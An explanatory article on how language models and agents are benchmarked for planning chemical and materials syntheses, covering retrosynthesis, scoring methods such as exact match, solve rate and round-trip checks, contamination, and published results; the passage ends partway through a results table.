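# Benchmarking frontier language models on scientific planning in chemistry and materials

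## What is a scientific planning task, and how does it differ from a science question?

A scientific planning task is a problem whose answer is a sequence of dependent steps or decisions leading to a stated goal. In chemistry and materials science, the goal is usually to make a substance, such as a drug molecule or a ceramic for a battery. The plan specifies the starting materials, what to do to them, in what order and under what conditions. Chemists routinely make such plans, and since about 2023 researchers have also used planning tasks to test large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

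Older tests of language models in science mostly work like exams. In tool-free question answering, a model answers separate questions from its own knowledge and reasoning, without search, code or databases. Each question has one correct answer that a program can check immediately, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. In a planning task, the steps depend on one another, so one bad step can spoil the whole plan. Many different plans may be acceptable, and nobody may know whether a plan works until someone has simulated it or carried it out.

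### One reaction as a question, a plan and a campaign

The Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a reaction widely used in drug chemistry, joins two carbon fragments, one with a halogen atom such as bromine and the other with a boron group. The reaction uses a palladium catalyst and a base. For example, bromobenzene and phenylboronic acid give biphenyl, which is two benzene rings joined by a single bond.

An exam question about this reaction might be: "A chemist uses 10 millimoles of bromobenzene with an excess of phenylboronic acid and isolates 1.23 grams of biphenyl. What is the percentage yield?" To answer it, the model uses the molar mass of biphenyl to calculate that 10 millimoles weigh 1.54 grams, then divides 1.23 by 1.54 to get 80%.

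In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) turned the same reaction into a planning task. Their system had a pipetting robot with a module for heating and shaking, and a set of stock solutions: phenylboronic acid, several halogen compounds, two catalysts, two bases, and phenylacetylene, which is used in a different coupling reaction. It had to pick the right coupling partners, find suitable conditions, calculate the volume of every reagent and write the code to drive the robot. Its choice of halogen compound and base varied between runs but was chemically sound each time. Even with sound chemistry, a wrong volume or a faulty command could have ruined the experiment.

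The third version is a campaign, a series of experimental rounds in which the results of one round guide the choice of the next. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) builds one from 5,760 small-scale Suzuki couplings that chemists at Pfizer had run and published. The model starts with the full results for one difficult group of starting materials. It then orders four rounds of 48 reactions from a list of 2,764, which covers twelve other pairs of starting materials, and sees the yields after each round. This allows an average of 16 reactions per pair, whereas the original screen tried 384 combinations of conditions on each. Textbook knowledge helps with the first round. After that, the model has to decide whether to confirm a promising catalyst on one pair or test it on another, and a failed reaction can be useful if it narrows the next choice.

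### Planning a molecule backwards

Organic chemists usually plan a synthesis by retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from the target molecule to compounds that a laboratory can buy. Paracetamol, for example, has a benzene ring with a hydroxyl group (oxygen and hydrogen) on one side and a nitrogen atom attached to a two-carbon acetyl group on the other. Chemists know a dependable reaction that forms the bond between the nitrogen and the acetyl group. Cutting that bond on paper leaves two pieces, which correspond to 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride. Suppliers sell both, so the plan is complete after one cut. In the laboratory, the reaction runs in the opposite direction, with the anhydride transferring an acetyl group to the nitrogen and leaving acetic acid as a by-product.

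Language models mostly read and write such molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. The cut looks like this:

`CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` → `Nc1ccc(O)cc1` + `CC(=O)OC(C)=O`

Capital letters represent ordinary atoms, and lowercase letters represent atoms in an aromatic ring. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and the two 1s mark the atoms that close the ring. Most hydrogen atoms are omitted. One misplaced character can make the string describe a different molecule or no molecule.

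Most targets need more than one cut. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Solvent*, give the general form. A plan is a tree *T* with the target *x* at its root; each reaction splits a molecule into simpler ones, and the branches end in leaves *L*(*T*). If *B* is the set of compounds on sale, the tree has to satisfy

root(*T*) = *x* and *L*(*T*) ⊆ *B*.

A complete sequence of reactions of this kind is a route, and *B* is the building-block stock, the list of purchasable compounds at which a route may end. A planner's solve rate is the share of targets for which it finds a route that ends entirely in the stock. The formula does not guarantee that the reactions would work, so tests often add a plausibility check, which uses a chemist's judgment, a set of rules or a trained model to assess whether each reaction is likely to succeed.

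Longer routes are harder to plan. In Pistachio Hard, one of the test sets that Wang and colleagues used, the reference routes average 7.5 reactions. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would get all the steps in a seven-step route right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

The steps in a real synthesis also depend on one another. *Rachel* (2026) starts from the observation that a cut can look reasonable on its own but leave pieces whose competing reactive groups complicate the rest of the route. Even 4-aminophenol has a hydroxyl group that can react with acetic anhydride. The nitrogen reacts faster, so controlling the amount of anhydride is enough to direct the reaction there. In a larger molecule, the chemist may have to mask one group early and unmask it several steps later, which a planner that looks at one cut at a time can miss.

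A target also rarely has only one right cut. Acetyl chloride would put the acetyl group on 4-aminophenol too, but a grader whose answer key lists only the anhydride would mark it wrong. *When Single Answer Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this objection to exact-match scoring.

### Planning a solid

Many ceramics, battery materials among them, come from solid-state synthesis: mix powders, then heat them until they react. Barium titanate, a ceramic used in capacitors, forms from barium carbonate and titanium dioxide:

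BaCO₃ + TiO₂ → BaTiO₃ + CO₂

The compounds on the left are the precursors, which a chemist mixes and heats to form the target material. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials* (Prein, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The chemist first mixes the powders until they are uniform, then heats them. This first heating, called calcination, drives off gases such as carbon dioxide and starts forming the target phase. A second and usually hotter heating, called sintering, fuses the grains into a dense solid. A full plan gives the precursors and their amounts, the milling, and a furnace programme with heating rates, temperatures, holding times and the atmosphere.

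These choices interact. Prein and colleagues cite an experiment in which an extra hour of milling lowered the calcination temperature needed for barium titanate by over 100 °C, so the right temperature depends on the mixing step. Alternatives are common here too. Lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, can be made from lithium carbonate or lithium hydroxide, and from more than one oxide of cobalt.

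The results of synthesizing a solid are especially hard to predict. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) note that the field lacks robust simulation models. They heated the same precursors for a battery electrolyte, Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, under 30 sets of conditions. According to X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays, the products ranged from none of the target to 95% by weight. Across all eight of their materials, seven of 240 samples fused to their crucibles, evaporated or were lost.

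Organic planners have more data but face a milder form of the same problem. *RetroPlanner* (2026) compares routes by reaction plausibility, by whether a second model predicts the intended product from the reactants, and by the price of the starting materials. It uses all three as proxies for experimental feasibility and leaves conditions, yield and safety to future work.

### Models, agents, scaffolds and oracles

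A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share the same base, to see what explicit reasoning adds. Many newer models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering.

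An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes down what it needs to know, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer. An agent planning a synthesis of paracetamol might search a supplier's catalogue for 4-aminophenol, find it on sale and stop there.

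A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Scaffolds differ in how much of the planning they do. In many route planners, a search algorithm selects the next molecule to break down, and the language model only makes suggestions. The scaffold in *Rachel* executes and checks the chemistry that the model proposes, but the model controls where to search and when to stop. A score therefore measures a combination of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, so Wen and Liu rank these combinations instead of models alone.

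A test with feedback also needs an oracle, a source that returns a result for each proposal. Five of the six campaigns by Wen and Liu look up recorded measurements, which are real but limited to experiments already done. The sixth uses a trained model to predict how a catalyst would perform. This model can make predictions for untried catalysts, but they may be wrong. Other tests use a simulation, as in *ChemDeduce* (2026), where a model identifies unknown chemicals by running experiments in a text-only simulated laboratory. A working laboratory would be the most faithful source of feedback, but also the slowest and most expensive.

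### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Before anyone had a benchmark for how well language models plan chemistry, two agents showed that the models could do it. Researchers used the existing test sets for route planning, such as USPTO-190 (190 molecules from patents, dating from 2020), to test search algorithms.

Coscientist, a system that Boiko and colleagues published in December 2023, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 four commands: search the web, run Python code, consult technical documentation and carry out an experiment. In one test, models planned the synthesis of seven familiar compounds, including paracetamol, aspirin and ibuprofen. People graded each procedure from 1 to 5, with anything below 3 a failure, and the researchers acknowledged that the grading was subjective. GPT-4 with web search received the maximum score in every trial for four of the seven compounds. Every model tested without web search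 got ibuprofen wrong. The graders had to know chemistry because a plausible procedure can fail. For example, adding a nitro group directly to aniline gives a mixture with very little of the desired nitroaniline, even though it looks like the obvious plan.

In the coupling experiment, Coscientist's first robot program used the wrong command name for the heating module. Coscientist looked up the documentation and corrected the program, and chemical analysis then found the expected products of both the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

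Bran and colleagues published the final version of ChemCrow in 2024. The review *From intuition to AI* describes it as GPT-4 with expert-designed tools for handling molecules, planning and executing syntheses, and assessing safety. Yu and colleagues count 18 tools but only 14 test tasks, most of them syntheses, and six tasks for Coscientist. They judged both evaluations too narrow and too qualitative to show how such agents would do across chemistry. Their objection is fair, because a handful of successes shows that something is possible but gives no failure rate and no basis for comparing models.

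### Four kinds of planning test

The benchmarks that followed fall into four groups.

Some planning tasks require the model to return a synthetic route to a target organic molecule. Wang and colleagues used targets from USPTO-190, ChEMBL-1000 (1,000 complex bioactive compounds) and two sets named after the Pistachio reaction database. *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* (2026) describes RetroBench, which also draws its targets from patent reactions but compares each answer with a recorded route. For *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, Kamber took four targets from university laboratories and had the professors judge the routes.

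Laboratory procedure tasks specify the reaction and test the model on how to carry it out. *ChemReason-Bench* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) turns 500 reactions into 7,306 tasks, such as putting steps in order or spotting a condition that cannot be right. *LabOPBench* (2026) instead poses open-ended decisions that depend on images and other evidence from the lab.

**Making and processing materials.** Prein and colleagues tested precursors and firing temperatures separately, and van Tilborg and colleagues had a model choose the better of two recipes. Neither task requires a whole plan, so a good score shows skill in only part of planning. *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers alloy processing in a suite named MatScope. In one part, the model forecasts a series of measurements and revises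 its forecasts as real values arrive.

In some tests, the model chooses a series of experiments on a budget and develops its plan as the results come in. Wen and Liu offer six such tests, four of them in chemistry and materials. In the project half of SDE, a benchmark by Song and colleagues, the model also works in a loop with feedback. The other half consists of ordinary questions.

If a model's training data contains a test's answers, or close copies of them, the model may recall a recipe that it could not have planned. This problem, called contamination, threatens any test built on published work. Kamber's unpublished targets are one defence. Van Tilborg and colleagues included three materials that nobody had reported making, and kept the names of all but one of their eight targets secret.

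| Benchmark | Date | What the model must produce | Feedback or tools | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO-190, ChEMBL-1000 and Pistachio sets, as run by Wang and colleagues | Sets 2020–2024; this version October 2026 | A complete route | Stock look-up, up to five turns | Route ends in stock and every reaction passes a validity check |
| RetroBench | 2023 | A complete route | Depends on the planner; most add a search algorithm | Exact match with recorded precursors, within the recorded depth |
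| Unpublished syntheses, Kamber | November 2026 | A complete route | Local code only, one attempt | Blind review by the professors who supplied the targets |
| ChemReason-Bench, Zhang and colleagues | July 2026 | Ordered, checked or completed procedure steps; choices and explanations | No experimental feedback | Largely automatic checks against operational constraints |
| Solid-state recipes, Prein and colleagues | June 2025 | Precursors; calcination and sintering temperatures | 40 worked examples in the prompt | Exact match for precursors; average error for temperatures |
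| 240 measured syntheses, van Tilborg and colleagues | November 2026 | The purer of two recipes | None for single choices; measured purities in a campaign version | Agreement with X-ray measurements |
| MatScope, Dong and colleagues | November 2026 | Estimates, comparisons and decisions about alloys | Varies by part: none, literature and calculation tools, or incoming measurements | Graded rubrics |
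| SDE, Song and colleagues | December 2025 | Answers to 1,125 questions; hypotheses in research projects | None for questions; simulations or experiments for projects | Accuracy for questions; quality of the outcome for projects |
| Autonomous Science Bench, Wen and Liu | October 2026 | Batches of experiments, then a predictive model | Results after every round; coding agent | Pass marks for both the experiments chosen and the model delivered |

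## How is a proposed synthesis route scored?

Benchmark designers cannot test hundreds of proposed routes in a laboratory, so they rely on indirect checks. They compare a route with a published one, check that its starting materials can be bought, use a second model to predict the products of its reactions, look for similar reactions in a database, or ask a chemist or a language model to judge it. A route can pass one check and fail another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which check produced it.

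### Three routes to paracetamol

Suppose a benchmark includes paracetamol as a target. The answer key lists one published route to it, and the building-block stock contains every starting material mentioned below.

The published route is the one-step reaction of 4-aminophenol with acetic anhydride. Call it the anhydride route.

The oxime route starts from 4-hydroxyacetophenone, in which the acetyl group is attached to the benzene ring with no nitrogen in between. Hydroxylamine converts the ketone into an oxime, which has a carbon–nitrogen double bond and a hydroxyl group on the nitrogen. An acid then moves the benzene ring from the carbon to the nitrogen (the Beckmann rearrangement) to give paracetamol. The chemical company Celanese patented this chemistry in the 1980s, so the route is a valid alternative.

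The first step of the water route works. Aniline and acetic anhydride give acetanilide, which is paracetamol without its hydroxyl group. The second step is supposed to add that group by treating acetanilide with water, but water cannot replace a hydrogen atom on the benzene ring. With enough acid and heat, water would split off the acetyl group instead.

Applying the rules by hand gives these expected verdicts:

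| Scoring rule | Anhydride route | Oxime route | Water route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the answer key | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| All starting materials in stock | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Round trip through a forward model | Pass | Probably pass | Probably fail |
| Precedent for every reaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Chemist's judgment of feasibility | Pass | Pass | Fail |

### Exact match

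Exact match is simplest for a single step. The model receives a product and returns a ranked list of reactant sets. Top-*k* accuracy is the share of products for which the recorded set appears among the first *k* answers:

Top-*k* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*Rᵢ* ∈ {*P*ᵢ,₁, …, *P*ᵢ,ₖ}]

Here *N* is the number of products, *Rᵢ* is the recorded set for product *i*, and *P*ᵢ,₁ to *P*ᵢ,ₖ are the model's first *k* answers. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a model ranks acetyl chloride first and acetic anhydride second as partners for 4-aminophenol, it fails at top-1 and passes at top-3. A molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, so the program first converts each string to a standard form.

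The usual test set is USPTO-50K, which contains 50,016 reactions in ten broad classes, taken from US patents. About 5,000 of them serve as test questions, nearly all with a single recorded answer. *SureRoute* (2026) tests general language models this way, using a prompt that requests up to five distinct answers per target.

RetroBench extends exact match to whole routes. A prediction passes if it has the same set of starting materials as the recorded route, so a route could pass with a faulty step in the middle. *Models Matter* (Torren-Peraire, Hassen et al., 2024) calls this building-block accuracy and distinguishes it from route accuracy, which also requires the right reactions and intermediates in the right order.

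The oxime route is used in industry, but it fails under either version, so exact match gives it the same zero as the impossible water route. *When Single Answer Is Not Enough* describes a similar case from USPTO-50K. The recorded answer joins two fragments by a Stille coupling, a palladium-catalysed reaction, here between a tin compound and a bromine compound. A planning model proposed the same coupling with chlorine in place of bromine, which exact match rejects. But the patent application the recorded answer came from also contains a chlorine version, for a molecule that differs from the target only in having a methoxy group in place of fluorine.

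*DeepRetro* (2025) reports the same problem with language models, which sometimes found the right key precursor but paired it with a different reactant from the recorded one. But some low scores reflect real failures. In *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023), GPT-4 without worked examples had a top-1 accuracy of 0.6% on USPTO-50K, against 53.6% for Chemformer, a small model trained on reactions. About a fifth of GPT-4's answers weren't valid SMILES, so they would have been wrong under any answer key.

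### Solve rate

Calculating the solve rate doesn't require a reference answer, because a program only has to check whether the route's starting materials are in the building-block stock.

This makes it possible to test molecules with no recorded route. ChEMBL-1000 has no reference routes, and Wang and colleagues did not use those in USPTO-190, which average 6.7 reactions each, for scoring. They took their stock from the 1 April 2026 catalogue of the chemical supplier eMolecules and froze it before testing began.

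The choice of stock affects the score. If the stock lacked 4-aminophenol, the anhydride route would need an extra step, such as reducing 4-nitrophenol. PaRoutes, a set of 10,000 patent routes that Torren-Peraire and colleagues used, comes with a stock that contains the starting materials of all its recorded routes. Every target therefore has at least one solution, whereas an arbitrary molecule may have no route from the compounds in a commercial catalogue.

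All three paracetamol routes pass, including the water route, because aniline, acetic anhydride and water are easy to buy. Solve rate measures whether a planner can connect a target to the catalogue, and it would be just as high for a planner that invented its reactions. This matters more for language models, which can write any reaction, than for older planners, which usually choose from reaction patterns extracted from real data. XtalPi's *SureRoute technical report* (2026) says that frontier models often write confident, professional-sounding routes that no chemist could execute. XtalPi develops a competing planner, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but solve rate does fail to check whether the reactions would work.

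### Running the reaction forwards

A round-trip check uses two models. The planner proposes reactants for a product. A forward-reaction model, trained to predict reaction products, is then given only those reactants. The step passes if the forward model predicts the original product. Round-trip accuracy is the share of proposals that pass, and a route passes if all its steps do.

A competent forward model should predict paracetamol for the anhydride route. Given acetanilide and water, it would more likely predict aniline or unchanged acetanilide, so the water route would fail. The oxime route should also pass, but the check is weaker here because it may omit reagents that contribute no atoms to the product, such as the acid that causes the Beckmann rearrangement. The model would then have to predict the rearrangement from the oxime alone.

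The forward model can also make the same mistakes as the planner, because both usually learn from patents, which mostly record reactions that worked. Such a forward model's training data contains few examples of reactants that fail to react, and the model generally predicts some product for any input. A planner trained against it may learn to propose whatever it accepts.

### A score for the whole route

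Wang and colleagues use neither an answer key nor a forward model. Their score multiplies a check on the route as a whole by a check on every reaction:

*S*(*T*) = *S*route(*T*) × ∏ *c*(*e*), with *c*(*e*) = *c*sup(*e*) × *c*atom(*e*)

Here *T* is the route and the product runs over all its reactions *e*. Each factor is either 0 or 1, so a single failure makes the score 0.

*S*route equals 1 if the route has the target at its root, contains at least one reaction, forms a connected tree without loops, and uses only starting materials from the stock. The other two factors, *c*sup and *c*atom, concern the individual reactions. For *c*sup, a program compares each step with reaction templates from ASKCOS, an open-source synthesis planner. A template is a general pattern of the bonds that a known reaction changes. For *c*atom, the program checks that the reactants contain enough atoms of the key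 elements to account for the product.

The anhydride route scores 1 × 1 = 1, and the oxime route, with two supported reactions, scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The water route passes the route-level check, and its first reaction scores 1. Its second reaction passes the atom check because water can supply the missing oxygen, but it should match no template, so the route scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If the planner had left out the water, the second reaction would also fail the atom check.

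Because the checks are multiplied, longer routes are more likely to fail, as in the earlier seven-step example. If each of *n* independent steps passes with probability *p*, the whole route passes with probability *pⁿ*. For a ten-step route with *p* = 0.9, this is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so a planner that gets 90% of steps right fails on about two-thirds of these routes. To pass 90% of them, it would need to get about 99% of steps right.

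The checker's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 5% of good reactions, it will reject about 40% of flawless ten-step routes (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Wrong acceptances are a problem when a planner has many attempts at each target. If 1% of bad routes pass, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent bad routes will pass.

The steps in a real route are not independent, so the simple formula can be too pessimistic. Suppose a planner gets every step right on half of its targets and 80% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 90% per step, but it completes 55% of ten-step routes because its errors cluster on the hard molecules. Checking each step separately may also miss failures, such as when a reactive group left by one step ruins the next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that computer checks cannot establish yield, selectivity, reproducibility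 or safety.

Earlier work on specialised models found that single-step accuracy is a poor predictor of success at finding routes. In 2024, Torren-Peraire and colleagues tested several single-step models within the same search algorithm, using 10,000 bioactive molecules and PaRoutes. Higher single-step accuracy did not reliably lead to more solved targets, though the choice of model raised the success rate by up to 28% over the usual baseline. They also concluded that USPTO-50K was too small and too uniform to predict how a model would perform on larger, more varied data. A single-step test covers one reaction per molecule, but a planner must also handle the intermediates that its earlier choices create.

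### ChemCensor

ChemCensor, the scoring program in *When Single Answer Is Not Enough*, rates the plausibility of a reaction from 0 to 5 according to how closely the reaction resembles ones that chemists have already reported. Its standard version uses 1.4 million reactions from US patents granted or filed between 1976 and 2016.

The program works in four steps. It first separates the reaction centre, meaning the atoms and bonds that change, from the functional groups that have to survive. In the anhydride route, the centre is the nitrogen of 4-aminophenol and the acetyl group it picks up, and the hydroxyl group on the ring has to survive. Next, the program searches the database for the same reaction centre. It then checks whether the surviving groups have appeared alongside that centre before, using a list of 516 functional groups. Finally, it assigns the score.

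A score of 1 means the match covers only the reacting atoms and their immediate neighbours. Scores of 2 to 4 require progressively more of the surrounding molecule to match, and an exact match with a reported reaction can score 5. A reaction scores 0 if the database has no example of its reaction centre, or if one of the surviving groups has never appeared with that centre. The second rule excludes reactions that generally work but would attack another part of this molecule.

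The oxime route should pass because both its reactions are well known, while the water route should get a 0 for its second step. The method's weakness is that it treats a lack of precedent as evidence against a reaction, so a new reaction that works would score 0. The paper gives the example of a Suzuki coupling with an unusual iodine compound, which is plausible but scores only 1 because few chemists have reported anything like it.

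Each model gave 15 answers per target, without tools and with reasoning at its default setting. The table shows the score of the best answer for each target, averaged over targets. The two test sets are URSA-expert-2026, which consists of 100 newly designed molecules, and a cleaned version of the USPTO-50K test set. The general models all date from 2025.

| Model | Type | New molecules | USPTO-50K |
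|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | General | 1.80 | Not tested |
| Grok 4.1 | General | 1.75 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 1.45 | 3.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 1.34 | 3.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | General | 0.39 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | General | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| NatureLM | Science | 1.57 | 3.99 |
| RetroDFM-R | Chemistry | 1.52 | 4.35 |
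| ether0 | Chemistry | 1.01 | 2.08 |
| C3LM, patent reactions only | Chemistry | 1.63 | 4.02 |
| C3LM, CREED only | Chemistry | 1.52 | 2.03 |
| C3LM, both, plus round-trip reward | Chemistry | 1.79 | 4.16 |

On the new molecules, the best general models scored about as well as the best specialised ones, but no model did well. Average scores were below 2 out of 5 even when counting only the best of 15 attempts, so many targets received weakly supported answers or none. On the patent molecules, RetroDFM-R, NatureLM and the C3LM versions trained on patent reactions beat every general model tested, but ether0 and the C3LM version trained only on CREED scored well below both Claude models.

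Scoring only the best answer also hides how little some models' answers vary. Only 8% of RetroDFM-R's answers on USPTO-50K were distinct and valid, or roughly one per target. Averaging over the first ten distinct answers, with missing ones counted as zero, lowered its score from 4.35 to 0.47. The average matters too, because a route planner needs alternatives in case the first choice fails.

Researchers at Insilico Medicine developed both the ChemCensor scoring rule and C3LM, one of the leading models. They trained C3LM partly on CREED, a dataset of 22.7 million reactions that they generated by computer from about 3,000 expert-written templates. CREED lists about 15 ways to make each product on average, whereas patent data mostly offers one. For the last C3LM model in the table, they added a training stage with a round-trip check as the reward. To avoid circularity, they left models trained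 on ChemCensor-approved reactions out of the main comparison. They also acknowledge that older, non-language models still propose more plausible reactions than any of these language models, at lower cost.

### Why familiar targets flatter a model

Every model with results on both sets did better on USPTO-50K, usually by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.37 there and 1.45 on the new molecules. *From Exact Match Dogma to Chemical Plausibility* (Lin, Vendin and colleagues, 2026), also from Insilico, attributes the high scores to data leakage. This is reasonable to suspect, because the underlying patent reactions have been freely available online for years and the makers of general models rarely disclose their training data.

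The C3LM results suggest that memorized answers are only part of the explanation. Before training one version on patent reactions, the researchers removed the overlap with the test sets. Its score still fell from 4.02 on USPTO-50K to 1.63 on the new molecules. The version trained only on CREED fell much less, from 2.03 to 1.52. Both versions started from a base model that scored zero on each set, so knowledge already in the base model is an unlikely cause. Broad familiarity with patent chemistry seems to raise the USPTO-50K score even when the model has never seen the test answers.

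ChemCensor's database probably widens the gap. It comes from the same patents as USPTO-50K, so a recorded USPTO-50K answer can match an entry exactly and score 5, while an equally good reaction on a new molecule may have no close precedent. The new molecules may also be harder to make. These effects are difficult to separate, but they all make a USPTO-50K score a poor predictor of how a model will handle an unfamiliar molecule.

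Removing exact duplicates of test molecules from the training data doesn't remove their close relatives. CREED's developers removed exact duplicates, but 14 molecules in the USPTO-50K test set still had a counterpart in CREED that differed only in the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms. Wang and colleagues found that about 5% of their test molecules still had a close relative in the training data, and that their model's success rate was only slightly lower on test molecules with unfamiliar ring frameworks.

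### Language models and chemists as judges

None of the rules so far measures whether a route follows the strategy a chemist wants. A chemist may prefer to build a difficult ring early, or to avoid masking and unmasking reactive groups. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to judge this. The chemist writes a request in ordinary language, such as "early imidazole ring formation". Conventional planning software, AiZynthFinder, generates candidate routes, and a program converts each one to text. A language model then comments on the reactions and scores the route out of 10 for how well it fits the request.

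To test the models as judges, the researchers wrote a script to score routes for each request. If the request was to form a ring early, the script finds the step that forms the ring and gives more points the further that step is from the final product. The researchers measured how closely the models' scores tracked the scripts' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the test, did best, while GPT-4o mini did no better than chance even on short routes. Performance dropped on the longest routes, which had up to 50 reactions. The models tended to lump reactions together and confuse their positions in the route. The researchers also noticed a bias towards short, optimistic answers.

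In a later version of the study, published in 2026, 36 chemists made 368 valid evaluations in a double-blind test and agreed with the system 71.2% of the time on average, according to EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step*. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) regards this as better evidence than inspecting a model's internal workings, because it uses an outside standard, but warns against inferring that the model thinks like a chemist. How impressive 71% is depends on how often two chemists would agree with each other and how often a guess would be right.

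A route can fit the requested strategy without working in the laboratory. Suppose a chemist requests a route to paracetamol that does not start from 4-aminophenol. The oxime route and the water route both meet this request, so a judge that scores only fit could give both full marks.

In a separate test, Bran and colleagues had models rate the elementary steps in reaction mechanisms, with one correct step and five wrong ones each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always rated the correct step highest in the three simplest reactions, but did so only 42% of the time in the hardest, compared with 17% for guessing. A language model of that generation could therefore help to rank routes, but could not reliably detect impossible reactions.

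A language model can write programs that check routes instead of judging the routes itself. *SynthStrategy* (2025) takes a model's descriptions of synthetic strategies and turns them into short Python programs that detect the same features in any route. These programs give the same result every time, and a chemist can read them to see what they count. XtalPi raises a related concern about planners that learn from their own successful routes. If the model also decides which routes succeeded, it may learn from routes it wrongly judged successful.

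Developers still test other scoring methods against the judgment of chemists, who can spot conflicts between distant steps, recognize a sound reaction that has no precedent, and weigh cost and safety. But chemists' time is expensive and they disagree with one another, so expert review usually covers few routes. Kamber's blind review by professors, for example, covered only four targets.

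## How well do language models plan routes to organic molecules?

Language models are used to plan routes in two ways, and published success rates often don't distinguish between them. In the first, the model writes the whole route, choosing where to split the molecule at each step and which starting materials to use. In the second, it guides a search program. A separate chemistry model proposes reactions, the program records them and checks the catalogue, and the language model chooses where to search next or intervenes when the search stalls.

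The set-up can matter more than the age of the model. In *DeepRetro*, a search system that uses the 2025 model Claude 4 Opus found routes for 183 of the 190 molecules in USPTO-190 (96%). The newer Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own routes in the test by Wang and colleagues and succeeded on 49 of 90 molecules from the same set (54%). That test was also stricter, because it checked whether each reaction was plausible.

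### Writing a route from memory

Even very large general models scored below 2% in a March 2026 test on RetroBench, which has 5,838 test molecules with recorded routes 2 to 13 steps deep. *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* gave each model one attempt per molecule and no way to look anything up. The prompts contained one or three worked examples and required a fixed answer format. The researchers turned on reasoning modes where available, tried three settings for output randomness, and kept each model's best result.

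DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.9%, GLM-5 1.8%, Qwen3.5-397B 1.6% and Kimi K2.5 1.0%. Three language models specialised in chemistry scored 0.5% or below. ReTriP, the planner that the paper introduces, reached 39.7% under the same one-attempt rule. Its score rose to 45.5% when it planned a route to each molecule 16 times, each time from a different SMILES spelling of the target, and took a vote.

ReTriP has 8 billion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the general models, and the model it was built from scored zero. It gained its advantage when researchers trained it on 46,458 molecules from the same patent collection as the test, then rewarded it for reaching the recorded starting materials.

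That training also taught ReTriP how far back the recorded routes tend to go, which helps because RetroBench accepts only the recorded starting materials. For example, if the recorded route to paracetamol begins with 4-aminophenol, a model that goes one step further back, to 4-nitrophenol, fails even though its synthesis is sensible. The general models had to guess such conventions from at most three examples, and the paper attributes part of their deficit to this. A score of 1.9% is therefore good evidence that these models could not reproduce patent routes, but weaker evidence that they could not plan a synthesis.

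Kimi K2.5 averaged 27% on the test by Wang and colleagues. That test used different molecules from the first, but it also accepted any plausible route and let the model consult a catalogue, both of which would favour the model.

### Writing a route with a catalogue to consult

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison using a fixed sample of 400 molecules covering a range of structures and difficulty: 160 from ChEMBL-1000, 90 from USPTO-190, 80 from Pistachio Reachable and 70 from Pistachio Hard. Each general model wrote its own routes, without a chemistry model to suggest reactions. It could submit a draft, learn which starting materials were for sale, and revise, for up to five turns and 32,000 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word). A route succeeded if its starting materials were all in the stock and every reaction passed the plausibility and atom checks.

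In one example, Solvent, the 8-billion-parameter planner that the researchers trained for this task, had to plan a route to a molecule containing piperazine, a ring with two nitrogen atoms. One nitrogen carried a methoxyphenyl group and the other carried a larger fragment. Solvent first planned to buy the piperazine with the methoxyphenyl group already attached, but the catalogue didn't list it. It then planned to start from piperazine with one nitrogen masked by a Boc group, attach the methoxyphenyl group to the free nitrogen, remove the mask, and attach the larger fragment in its place. The masking only makes sense because of a reaction two steps later, so the plan required some foresight.

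The table's success column averages the four test sets with equal weight. The number of successful routes is calculated from the success rate on each set. In the last column, a route counts only if a forward-reaction model's first 20 predictions for every step include that step's product.

| Model | Routes ending in stock, of 400 | Successful routes, of 400 | Average success | Every step passes round trip |
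|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 289 | 250 | 63.6% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 309 | 254 | 63.0% | 13.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 295 | 239 | 59.2% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 300 | 240 | 58.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 304 | 227 | 56.5% | 14.4% |
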